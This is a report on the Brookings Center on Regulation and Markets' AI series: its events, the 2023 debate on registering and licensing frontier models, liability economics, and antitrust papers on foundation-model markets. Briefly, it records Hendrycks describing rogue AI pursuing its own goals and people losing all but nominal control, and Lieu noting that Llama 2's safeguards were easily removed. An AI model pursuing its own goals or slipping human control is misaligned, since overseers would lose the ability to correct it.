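# AI regulation at the Brookings Center on Regulation and Markets: events and papers since 2022

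## The center, its AI series and the record of its events

The Center on Regulation and Markets is part of the Economic Studies program at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Sanjay Patnaik directs it. Brookings describes the center's work as "independent, non-partisan research on regulatory policy, applied broadly across microeconomic fields". In practice, the center mostly studies how particular rules affect particular markets. Besides AI, it worked on biosafety rules, student visas and carbon removal in 2026. It also maintains an online tracker for following selected regulations through rulemaking.

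In 2021 the center started a series called "The Economics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies" (the AI series), which includes events and papers. Patnaik has moderated several of the events. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also appears often in the early years. He was a fellow at the center in 2022 and a nonresident Brookings fellow by September 2023.

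Two other Brookings bodies hold AI events that are easy to mistake for the center's. The Center for Technology Innovation, under Nicol Turner Lee, is part of the Governance Studies program and works entirely on technology policy. One of its past webinars covered the problems of building and running data centers. The Hamilton Project, under Aviva Aron-Dine, is part of Economic Studies, like the Center on Regulation and Markets, but it covers economic policy broadly, including regulation. In February 2026 it released an essay on AI and work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, along with a public discussion among the three.

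Staff from different Brookings programs appear at the same AI events. When The Hamilton Project held a webinar on the growing use of algorithms, Aron-Dine gave the welcome, Patnaik moderated and Turner Lee sat on the panel. Governance Studies has also hosted AI discussions with other staff, including one on AI safety in November 2023 moderated by a fellow of Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (Brookings, 2023).

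### Some basic ideas

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, or a more capable one in development, so a model that was on the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. Antitrust law prohibits firms from monopolizing a market or agreeing not to compete with each other. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, either because one was careless (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability).

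An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, as when smoke from a factory harms neighbors who neither own the factory nor buy its goods. Economists treat externalities as one of the main reasons to regulate, because buyers and sellers have little reason to consider costs that others bear. Liability is one way to make them do so, since neighbors who can sue can make the factory pay for the harm.

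### Why the series began

The center gave its reasons for the series in a short announcement, Brookings' *Introducing the new series*. AI had been improving quickly and had outperformed people at image recognition since 2015, as measured by the annual ImageNet contest. Private investment in AI for drugs and drug discovery reached $13.8 billion in 2020, 4.5 times the figure for 2019. Mentions of AI in the Congressional Record tripled from one Congress to the next. The investment and Congressional Record figures come from the 2021 edition of the AI Index Report, a yearly statistical survey of the field. They measure money and political attention but don't show whether any particular market needed a new rule.

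The center justified the series mostly by the speed of change. It argued that markets were changing faster than in earlier periods of technological progress, and that the technology was so far ahead of the rules that policymakers would need new ways of making decisions. The series would therefore bring together "experts of diverse viewpoints" from economics, law, political science and business strategy to consider "whether—and how" to regulate. But by arguing that policymakers needed new approaches, the center had already gone a good way toward answering the "whether".

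Parts of the announcement look dated in 2026. It grouped AI with cryptocurrency, non-fungible tokens and recombinant DNA, while the newest items in the series, all from the second half of 2026 or just before it, concern AI and workers. The risks described in the announcement were also purely economic and social: lost jobs, unfair treatment of customers, and gains that go to a few. It did not mention AI as a danger to public safety, a concern that entered the center's program two years later.

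The announcement includes Brookings' standard statement on funding. Brookings gets its money from an endowment and from foundations, corporations, governments and individuals. It lists its donors in annual reports and says that no donation influences what an author concludes. This general statement about the whole institution does not specify whether a company that sells AI has paid for any part of the AI series, and finding out would have to start with the donor lists. Brookings adds that each publication represents only its authors' views. The center therefore has no house position on questions such as licensing AI models or breaking up technology companies, and it would be a mistake to quote a paper from the series as if it stated one.

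### Working papers, commentary and the Incubator

Besides holding public events, the center issues numbered working papers. According to Brookings' *Center on Regulation and Markets Working Papers*, they offer new research and evidence from the center's own scholars and outside contributors. Of these, Jai Vipra and Korinek's study of market concentration among the makers of foundation models matters most for antitrust.

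Commentary is shorter and comes out more often. In the first nine days of October 2025 the center posted pieces by Chi Nguyen and Robert Seamans, by Aaron Klein and Alan Cui, and by Malihe Alikhani and Sabit Hassan. A year later the AI series had turned heavily toward employment. Brookings' *The Economics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, the page that collects the series, has three pieces from the fall of 2026:

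- "Workforce policy for the age of AI", by Guy Ben-Ishai and Neil Thompson (September 15)
- "Still waters, rapid currents", by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, on early changes in the labor market under generative AI (October 6)
- "A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era", by Robert Litan (October 30)

The center also runs a closed forum, the Brookings AI Policy Idea Incubator, which Patnaik launched in 2023 to address what Brookings calls an "informational gap": companies that develop AI know a great deal that the officials regulating it do not, so the officials react late. If the two groups met early and regularly with academics and think tank researchers, they might spot problems sooner and arrive at rules that protect people without stifling innovation or competition.

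The Incubator began with three areas: productivity, competition and employment. The productivity work is about how to spread AI through the economy quickly while sharing the gains with the workers it disrupts. The competition work is about frontier systems, whose high fixed costs and small number of makers could harm competition among AI models and in the industries that come to depend on them. The employment work covers job losses, taxes, the safety net, and what happens to the meaning people draw from their jobs if AI takes over much of the work.

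By late 2026 the Incubator's page listed three meetings, all private and by invitation. The first, a virtual roundtable on June 20, 2023, was about regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable foundation models, which might be powerful enough to endanger public safety. Participants also discussed how the government could build the capacity to regulate AI, including how to attract and keep skilled staff. The agenda on May 9, 2024 was much broader, covering competition, labor markets, industry and global trends, US competitiveness, national security and geopolitics. The meeting on April 23, 2025 covered recent advances and the outlook for AI capabilities, federal and state legislation, labor markets, and economic growth. Frontier regulation, the special focus in 2023, did not have its own heading in either later year.

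Brookings publishes these themes and the kinds of people who came, but no names or positions. An executive or a congressional aide will probably speak more freely in private, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the meetings have narrowed the gap, or whether companies mainly used them to press their own case with the people who might regulate them.

Korinek introduced a conference at Brookings on governing transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy), and its program gives some idea of who attends such events. The program, on Korinek's website, lists 46 participants, seven of whom worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Others came from the White House, the Defense Department and the International Monetary Fund. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the keynote in the session on regulating increasingly advanced AI. Patnaik attended, but the program does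 not list the center as host, and the Incubator's guest lists may well have been different.

### The public events, 2022 to 2026

The center was already holding public talks on AI in 2021. In Brookings' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Economy* (2021), Patnaik interviewed Katya Klinova, who led research on AI and labor at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

All three events of 2022 took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and all three dealt with work and incomes. Brookings' *AI, Innovation, and Welfare* (2022) was a conversation between Korinek and the Columbia economist Joseph Stiglitz. According to Brookings' description, it built on their research on AI, income distribution, unemployment and how to steer technological progress. The center invited Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, to give the keynote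 at Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Upskilling* (2022), an event on retraining. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Korinek spoke with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford about the "Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson's name for the danger of building AI to imitate people rather than to extend what they can do. Brookings (2022) published the transcript.

After ChatGPT's release, the center turned to frontier AI. Brookings' *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an event held that September, covered how to regulate systems more advanced than ChatGPT in advance. It opened with Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress from California. The center returned to frontier systems at greater length in the full-day Global Conference on Frontier AI, which it hosted jointly with European University Viadrina, a German university. Session topics included regulatory foundations, cybersecurity, elections, climate and privacy.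 The conference must have taken place after July 2023, when Twitter changed its name, because Brookings invited questions for the speakers on "X/Twitter".

The center returned to the subject of work in April 2024 with a panel. Its questions included whether AI would support workers or replace them, according to the notice reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Work in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024). At the end of that year, the center turned to energy. Brookings' *Leveraging artificial intelligence to tackle climate change* (2024), a joint event with Duke University, covered AI both as a help in cutting emissions and as a new source of demand for power.

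In 2026 the center held *AI and economic mobility*, a conversation with Neil Thompson of MIT, and two events on electricity costs. *Why are electricity prices rising in the US*, in March, covered prices in general, and *AI and energy costs*, in November, covered AI's role in them. Both energy events belong to a separate series, *Reimagining Modern-day Markets and Regulations*, so a reader who looks only at the AI series will miss them.

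| Date | Event | Speakers, and any research discussed |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 2022 | AI, Innovation, and Welfare | Joseph Stiglitz (Columbia) with Anton Korinek; their research on AI and income distribution and on steering technological progress |
| October 6, 2022 | Artificial Intelligence and Upskilling | Andrew Ng (keynote), Alberto Rossi (Georgetown), David Estrada (Nuro), Morgan Frank (Pittsburgh), Gad Levanon (Burning Glass Institute), Loni Mahanta (Brookings) |
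| November 2, 2022 | The "Turing Trap" | Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford) with Korinek; Brynjolfsson's essay of that name |
| September 14, 2023 | Frontier AI regulation | Rep. Ted Lieu with Korinek, then a panel of experts |
| After July 2023 | Global Conference on Frontier AI | Organizers: Sanjay Patnaik, Philipp Hacker (Viadrina), Sarah Hammer (Wharton School) |
| April 25, 2024 | Work in the age of artificial intelligence | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Daniel Susskind (Oxford and King's College London), Russell Wald (Stanford) |
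| December 2, 2024 | Leveraging artificial intelligence to tackle climate change | Helena Fu (Department of Energy), Himanshu Gupta (ClimateAi), Ronnie Chatterji (Duke), with Patnaik and others |
| March 2, 2026 | Why are electricity prices rising in the US | Joseph Bowring (Monitoring Analytics), Brendan Pierpont (Energy Innovation), Abe Silverman (Johns Hopkins), Ryan Wiser (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) |
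| June 10, 2026 | AI and economic mobility | Neil Thompson (MIT) with Patnaik |
| November 19, 2026 | AI and energy costs | A 90-minute session, in person and online |

Brookings has published transcripts for at least six of these ten events, and much of what can be known about the arguments comes from them. The transcripts are rough. Brookings marks the September 2023 one as uncorrected, and in it Patnaik appears to introduce himself as director of "the Center of Regulation of Markets", though the name is correct a few lines earlier (Brookings, 2023). The cover of the December 2024 transcript lists a "moerator" (Brookings, 2024). These errors are harmless, but similar ones could change a number or drop a "not", so an odd-looking sentence is worth checking against the recording.

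Even a perfect transcript is only weak evidence that a speaker such as Lieu or Stiglitz was right, though it is good evidence of the view they held that day. Nobody reviews panelists' remarks before they go out, the center chooses whom to invite, and people simplify when they speak on stage. Any figure they cite is only as reliable as the study behind it, which they seldom name.

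## Regulating the most advanced models: registration, licensing and liability

In the center's work, the economic case for regulating AI starts from the fact that an AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Avital Balwit, who was then at Oxford, set out this case in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), six months before ChatGPT came out. They wrote the paper for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, and Brookings also published it as one of the center's working papers.

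"Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguished two kinds, according to whose goals those are. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, their word for whoever builds and runs it. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects.

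Direct alignment can fail because operators misjudge what they want or convey it badly, or because the system carries it out badly. In one of the paper's examples, a man trying to reach his brother Jonathan tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his boss instead. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering would help in the first case, but in the second Mark has no reason to use it.

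Korinek and Balwit treat polarization as an externality. They want someone to weigh such harms against the benefits rather than eliminate every externality, since a system that displaces some jobs may create enough value to be worth having. That requires knowing what society prefers, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under fairly mild conditions, no method short of dictatorship can always combine individual rankings into one complete, consistent ranking.

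They therefore settle for a partial ranking. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C, but people disagree about B and C. An AI system that picks B when it could have had A is socially misaligned. If only B and C are available, there is no agreed answer, and the choice has to be made through politics. On this view, the case for intervention is strongest for harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as an engineered pandemic. It is much weaker when the question is how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. The distinction also doesn't determine which policy tool to use, which was most of what the speakers argued about when the center discussed frontier models in public.

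### Registration first, licensing later

The event of September 14, 2023 came three months after the Incubator's closed roundtable on frontier AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, compared AI to a large ocean and a small lake. The ocean holds the uses nobody needs to regulate, such as a toaster with a preference for bagels. In the lake he put three groups of risks:

- AI that can "destroy the world", for example by launching nuclear weapons or by helping terrorists make a virus
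- AI that can kill individuals, such as a faulty self-driving car
- AI that does widespread harm without killing anyone, such as biased software for hiring or facial recognition (in his view the hardest group)

Lieu preferred giving regulators authority over AI to passing a separate law for each use. His bill on facial recognition had taken more than two years to prepare, and he thought Congress could not repeat that for every harmful application. Regulators also work on a subject every day and can correct their own mistakes, whereas Congress has to pass another law to fix a mistake in a statute. He had no preference between creating one new AI agency and strengthening the powers of several existing ones.

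Lieu wanted a national commission to advise on that choice. Its members would come from government, industry, labor and civil society, according to Government Technology's *Risk, Reward and Regulation*, and Lieu promised that the public would know whom they had consulted. He also thought the delay would let Congress see which of the predicted harms happened. That makes sense for biased hiring software, but it is a poor way to learn about engineered viruses, which were in his first group.

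When Korinek asked about making companies register their most advanced systems, Lieu was open to it but doubted it would add much. He said few companies or countries could build such models. ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 expensive Nvidia chips, so the government basically knew who was building them.

Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist who then directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, replied, "I don't think we really do." People can know that a company is training a large model without knowing what the model can do. Hadfield said developers had disclosed basic facts about GPT-3 but not about the largest models that followed.

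Hadfield had worked out a registration proposal with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would register each of its largest models with a national agency and disclose the model's size, training data, known capabilities, and the tests the developer had run. Nobody could lawfully sell an unregistered model or buy its services. She compared this to the requirement that corporations register before doing business in a state. The ban would make the disclosures hard to skip and let the agency attach conditions to registration. For instance, the agency could cancel the registration of a developer that served a prohibited user or a particular foreign state.

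The register would be the "seed crystal" for a larger agency. Its scientists and regulatory experts would use the disclosures to develop standards. Licensing could come later, with required tests and rules on data and cybersecurity. Hadfield and Korinek had both contributed to "Frontier AI Regulation", a longer paper on such rules. Forrest's *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier* quotes that paper's definition of a frontier model as one that "could possess capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". An official would find this definition hard to apply before testing the model, which is one reason to begin with a register based on size.

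Hadfield suggested a similar regime for computing power. Large data centers would register and report any use above a set level, and the government would track the most powerful chips. It could then cut off the computing power a criminal group needed to build a model.

These proposals are weakest for models that anyone can download. A bank would probably not risk using an unregistered model, but a criminal with a free copy has no reason to care whether it is registered. Lieu raised the problem of Llama 2, a Meta model whose safeguards users could remove fairly easily, and said he had not decided whether the law should allow such releases.

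### Why competition matters

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had organized the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lieu and Korinek signed it. At Brookings, Hendrycks named four kinds of risk: malicious use, accidents, competitive pressure (or "structural" risk), and rogue AI systems that pursue goals of their own. His main worries for the next few years were malicious use and competitive pressure.

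Hendrycks described competition as a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them spend more on safety, but one that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. So each keeps racing, even if all of them think the race is dangerous. He gave OpenAI as an example. It began as a nonprofit and took on a profit-making structure to raise capital. Some employees who were unhappy with its direction left to found Anthropic, which in his view ended up behaving much the same way.

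The history fits his argument, though it would also fit a simpler explanation, that founders wanted to build the best models and needed money to do it. If Hendrycks is right, companies will tend to break voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive, while a rule that binds every developer would not put careful ones at a disadvantage. He also argued that companies would eventually hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refused would lose business. This would leave people with only nominal control, even if no AI system had plotted to take over.

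### Thierer's objections and the replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the proposals were more dangerous than the risks they addressed. That month, he wrote on Technology Liberation Front (2023) that government control over computation and science was a "very real existential risk", while the one from powerful AI was hypothetical.

At the event he argued that the United States already regulates AI. By his count, it has 434 federal agencies with 2.2 million employees. The Food and Drug Administration oversees AI in medical devices, other agencies cover cars and drones, and the Federal Trade Commission had warned companies against lying about what their AI could do. He suggested using these agencies before adding another layer of regulation.

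Hadfield agreed that these tools were useful. She saw a regulatory gap around autonomous systems, which can act in markets and politics but don't fit into any one agency's field, and she doubted that the usual rulemaking could keep up. She also worried that university researchers could no longer reproduce or test the most important technology of the day. Thierer answered that no technology had ever received so much study before its wide release. The internet, by contrast, had barely come up in the telecommunications debates of 1996. But Hadfield's point was about models that companies haven't released, and officials can learn very little about those from public debate about AI in general.

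Thierer also wanted rules to target outcomes rather than system design or computing power. Hendrycks replied that computing power is an input that "strongly predicts the outputs", and that the United States has real influence over the supply of chips. The two approaches suit different harms. A court can order compensation after a hiring program discriminates, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Thierer's best example fits poorly with his warning against treating innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", because the FDA reviews many medical devices before anyone may sell them.

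Thierer's most practical objection was that rivals abroad would not comply. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Meta's largest Llama model had 70 billion. He asked how Washington, which could control Meta, would control Falcon. He did not trust treaties either, saying that the Soviet Union, South Africa and Israel had all signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and cheated. He was wrong about Israel, which had not signed, but the Soviet program was real and very large.

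He supported the point with figures on supercomputers. A couple of weeks earlier, he said, China had reached 227 of the world's top 500 systems, while the United States had fallen to a record low of 118. Those numbers were almost four years old and match the November 2019 list from TOP500 (2019), the project that compiles the ranking. The latest list when Thierer spoke, from June 2023, had 150 American systems and 134 Chinese ones, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains Sole Exaflop Machine and Retains Top Spot*. The United States had gained 24 systems in six months, and China had lost 28.

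China's real total was probably higher, since its submissions had been incomplete for years, according to insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023). The 2019 count, however, had made China look stronger than it was. Most of its systems were web and cloud machines, according to HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019), and the United States still had a larger share of the list's total computing performance, 37.8 percent to China's 31.9 percent.

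Hendrycks did not notice the date. He guessed that Thierer's figures were for machines built on ordinary processors (CPUs) and said that American companies dominate in GPUs, the chips that matter for AI. He was roughly right about the list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) counted 184 systems with accelerators, a category that includes GPUs, so nearly two-thirds had none. But the ranking doesn't show who leads in AI computing, because entry is voluntary and many of the largest AI clusters are never entered.

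Hendrycks thought countries could at least agree to cooperate on dangers that threaten all of them, such as bioweapons or losing control of military AI. Thierer did not believe that China would be an honest partner. China had brought in binding rules for generative AI a month earlier, on August 15, but a speaker at a July event had linked them to the Communist Party's worries about controlling information (Brookings, 2023). The rules show that Beijing will regulate its own companies, but they don't show that it would keep an agreement with Washington.

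By the end, the panelists agreed more than their language suggested. All of them accepted some transparency, although Thierer wanted to protect trade secrets and security. He had also said earlier that he was "all right with certain types of registration". Hadfield did not want to jump straight to licensing, because nobody yet knew which safeguards to require. They still disagreed about whether to create a new agency, whether to control computing power, and how far to trust other governments. Korinek also warned that regulation could protect the largest firms from new competitors.

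### The Global Conference on Frontier AI

The center's joint conference with Viadrina on September 17, 2024, was also a meeting of RECSAI, an international group of experts on AI law, economics and computer science. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation funds the group.

Sahel Assar, a lawyer who leads the digital assets practice at the firm Buchanan, moderated the session on regulatory foundations, according to Buchanan's *Regulatory foundations for AI governance* (2024). Caroline Pham, a commissioner at the CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator, was due to join the panel on cybersecurity and systemic risk, according to the agency's *Commissioner Pham to Speak at The Brookings Institution’s Global Conference* (2024). Her inclusion is consistent with Thierer's account of existing agencies taking up AI within their own fields. The organizers' notices list the agenda but don't record the speakers'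 arguments or main disagreements.

None of the announced sessions was about liability. Georgetown held a separate conference on that subject ten days later, with a program that covered topics from negligence and product liability to the First Amendment (Georgetown Law, *AI on Trial*, 2024).

### How liability works, and where it fails

Liability needs no register or new agency. It leaves prevention to developers, who usually know more than officials about how to make their models safer. The second Mark might change his recommendation system if the people it harmed could make him pay damages.

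Liability has a limit because developers can't pay more than they have. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million. More safety testing would cost $10 million and halve the chance, reducing expected harm by $25 million, so the testing is worthwhile for society.

However much a court awards, the developer can lose only its $2 billion in assets. Its expected liability is therefore $2 million, which the testing would reduce to $1 million. The developer would be spending $10 million to save $1 million. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Under strict liability, this developer would need assets of $20 billion before the testing paid for itself.

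Negligence works somewhat better in this example. If courts treat the testing as reasonable care, a developer that does it owes nothing after an accident, so the testing is worth its cost to a developer with $10 billion in assets. But courts have to know what reasonable care is, and Hadfield's remark that nobody knew which safeguards to require applies to judges as much as to a licensing agency. Victims may also struggle to prove which model contributed to a harm, or whether its developer or its user was to blame. If the harm is as diffuse as polarization, there may be no one whose loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

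Compulsory insurance could restore the developer's incentive to test. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover in the example would cost $50 million without the testing and $25 million with it, so spending $10 million on testing would save the developer $25 million in premiums. This requires an insurer that can pay out $50 billion and can tell good testing from bad. No such insurer exists for the worst harms on Lieu's list, and compensation would be of little use after them. Liability therefore seems better suited to his second and third groups than to his first.

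More recent proposals combine liability with oversight. A 2025 panel summarized in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discussed courts alongside sector rules and safe harbors, which protect companies that meet set conditions. The organization Fathom wants governments to authorize independent bodies to check AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A developer that passed would start any lawsuit with a presumption in its favor and might find insurance easier to get. Fathom's proposal resembles the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield mentioned at Brookings, in which governments license private regulators and hold them accountable for results. The danger is that the checks become too easy to pass and mainly protect developers from claims by people they have harmed.

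### The 2023 positions since then

Lieu's bill for an outside commission died when that Congress ended in January 2025. House leaders had meanwhile set up a task force of House members, with Lieu as a co-chair. Its December 2024 report covered much of what he had wanted the commission to study.

Hadfield's case for visibility had more success at first. Six weeks after the event, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which supplied the concrete threshold Thierer had complained was missing. But the order did not make reporting a condition of sale, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union put its reporting requirement into legislation, which is harder to undo. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above a lower threshold of 10^25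 operations, and lets the Commission fine them from August 2026. Any fixed threshold will need revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing.

Self-regulation has also produced some results. By its own account, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, has in nearly three years set up a system for sharing information about threats and put more than $10 million into safety and security research, a small sum for companies of this size. All six members are American, so the forum doesn't resolve the problem Thierer himself raised of how to bring in developers abroad.

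That question has become harder because Chinese laboratories now release capable models that anyone can download for free. A House hearing included a warning that much of the world would build on them, in a statement published in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Thierer was right to worry about this, even though his supercomputer figures were out of date. The spread of these models also weakens Lieu's reason for doubting registration, which was that only a few known companies mattered.

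Some people who share Thierer's instincts have come to accept some of his opponents' ideas. One panelist who had worked in the Trump administration argued that existing liability and product-safety law should come first, but thought transparency laws were justified for rare catastrophes, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Inclusion Innovation & the Future of AI*. The prospects for Hendrycks's international standards look worse. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found that the United Nations' forum on AI made progress that summer, while the United States and China, which have the most advanced models, moved further apart.

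## Antitrust for AI markets and rules for algorithms in finance

In September 2023, the center published *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), which concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it at lower total cost than several could. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among less capable models. That month, Korinek also warned that regulation could protect the largest AI firms from new competitors.

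### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

An AI developer must spend heavily on computing power, data and skilled staff before it can sell anything. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Adapting a finished model to one customer's needs costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little.

They describe these costs in words, but a standard formula shows the main point. If training costs F, each use costs c, and customers make q uses, the average cost of a use is F/q + c. This falls as q grows because the training cost is spread over more uses.

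Suppose training costs $1 billion, each use costs 1 cent, and customers want 100 billion uses. A single supplier spends $2 billion in total, or 2 cents per use. If two suppliers split the market, each has to train its own model, so together they spend $3 billion, or 3 cents per use. The result depends on how large the market is compared with the cost of training:

| Uses | Training cost per model | Average cost, one supplier | Average cost, two suppliers |
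|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $1 billion | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| 1 trillion | $1 billion | 1.1 cents | 1.2 cents |
| 1 trillion | $10 billion | 2 cents | 3 cents |

Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would avoid duplicate training costs but would also gain a lot of market power. Its lower costs therefore wouldn't guarantee lower prices. For example, a monopolist with an average cost of 2 cents might charge 6, while two rivals might push the price down to little more than 3.

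That is why they care about contestability, or how easily a new firm can enter and challenge the incumbent. If a newcomer could enter and leave without losing money, the threat of entry would keep the monopolist's price close to 2 cents. But a newcomer can't recover the billion it spends on training. The incumbent has already paid for its own model and can cut its price toward 1 cent as soon as a rival appears, so a firm that expects this may never enter.

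Economies of scope add to the leader's advantage. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one company can serve both groups of customers more cheaply than two specialists could. Late entrants also struggle because large technology companies control most of the data people generate online, chips were scarce in 2023, and a new firm often has to hire its researchers away from the leaders. The leaders had also become more secretive, with OpenAI withholding even the size of GPT-4.

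A Google engineer argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because small open models could learn by imitating the output of large ones. Vipra and Korinek countered with research showing that models trained this way did well on general questions but lacked the larger models' breadth and depth.

### From the model to the markets that use it

Vipra and Korinek were especially worried that a dominant developer would extend its power into the industries that use its model. For example, a company might sell legal research and rent the best model to do it. If the model's developer then starts its own legal research service, the developer can charge the company more for the model, delay its access to new versions, or cut it off.

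Their own examples from 2023 were milder. OpenAI gave a few companies early access to GPT-4, including the payments firm Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. Microsoft and Google were both adding AI to their office software, each for $30 per user per month. ChatGPT could order groceries through an outside service, so OpenAI might be able to influence which grocer got the business.

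The same problem can arise with suppliers. Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing provider when other developers were short of servers. The two companies agreed to loosen that arrangement in 2025, without an antitrust order.

### Antitrust and quality standards

Vipra and Korinek proposed using antitrust to keep the market open to challengers. Authorities would look closely at mergers, purchases of startups and exclusive contracts, and discourage clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Breaking up companies, as the government did with AT&T, would be a last resort.

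Vipra and Korinek also wanted regulators to watch for predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising prices. ChatGPT was free at launch, although Altman put the cost of a chat at "single-digit cents". But new firms often give products away simply to win customers, and it is hard to prove that a firm plans to monopolize. As a first step, they suggested that authorities regularly collect information on developers' costs.

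Even a contestable market may have only one or two leaders, whose customers can't easily leave if quality is poor. Vipra and Korinek wanted these firms to meet standards for reliability, privacy and equal access as well as safety. They thought it might eventually make sense to regulate the leaders like public utilities, possibly with licenses. They were more cautious about price caps, because a regulator would not know the firms' true costs, which were changing quickly.

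These two remedies can work against each other. Suppose the standards cost each developer $500 million, regardless of how many customers it has. In the first row of the table, this would add half a cent per use for a single supplier, but one cent per use for each of two suppliers. Vipra and Korinek recognized that compliance costs favor large firms, and they left it to antitrust authorities to offset this effect.

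The paper discloses that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all support Brookings, which partly answers the funding question left open by the AI series' announcement. There is little sign that this support made the paper more lenient, since it considers barring cloud providers from investing in model developers, which would have restricted at least three of the four donors. But a single paper doesn't show whether donors affect which subjects an institution studies.

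### The revised paper

A little over a year later, Korinek and Vipra described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). OpenAI had been well ahead with GPT-4 in 2023, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. The journal *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025.

The count of 16 overstates competition among the best models, because the original GPT-4 was then 20 months old. Korinek and Vipra had better evidence from a public ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. If one model scores Δ points more than another, its expected chance of being preferred is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so its expected chance of beating Google's was only 55.3 percent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still catch up.

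Prices had fallen too, with OpenAI cutting its price for a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months. The leaders' prices reportedly barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the first row of the table, that price would be 1 cent, and each of the two suppliers would lose its entire $1 billion training cost.

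Firms can't keep losing money forever. Korinek and Vipra feared that AI would develop like digital platforms, where years of losses drove out most competitors and left one or a few firms with most of the market, a process they called "tipping". User data can improve the leader's model, and habit keeps customers from switching, although a ChatGPT user gains little directly when other people join.

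Korinek and Vipra's newest argument was that a laboratory with the best internal AI model can use it to develop the next one faster, and may pull further ahead each time unless progress becomes harder quickly enough to cancel the advantage. Spending on computing power for frontier models had also been growing about threefold a year, which pushes the market toward fewer firms unless demand grows as well, as in the last two rows of the table. They did not know whether spending or demand would grow faster.

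Korinek and Vipra changed their remedies to match, discussing data sharing, easier switching between models, and quick outside access to the leaders' research and best tools. Data sharing conflicts with privacy law, and publishing a powerful model could be dangerous. They kept the comparison with utilities mostly as an argument for equal access. They also gave more credit to vertical integration, which can lower prices because one company adds a single profit margin where two companies would each add their own.

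A newer gap in merger law was that a company could hire a startup's staff and license its technology without buying the startup. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the startup $650 million for a license. Korinek and Vipra called such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy".

### The market in late 2026

Very few firms lead the market, though it has not tipped to a single one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic, with annualized revenue of $81 billion, and OpenAI, with about $70 billion. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, apparently meant Anthropic and Google. Three leaders is probably a fairer count than two. The newsletter Interconnects has counted four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through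 the developer's service.

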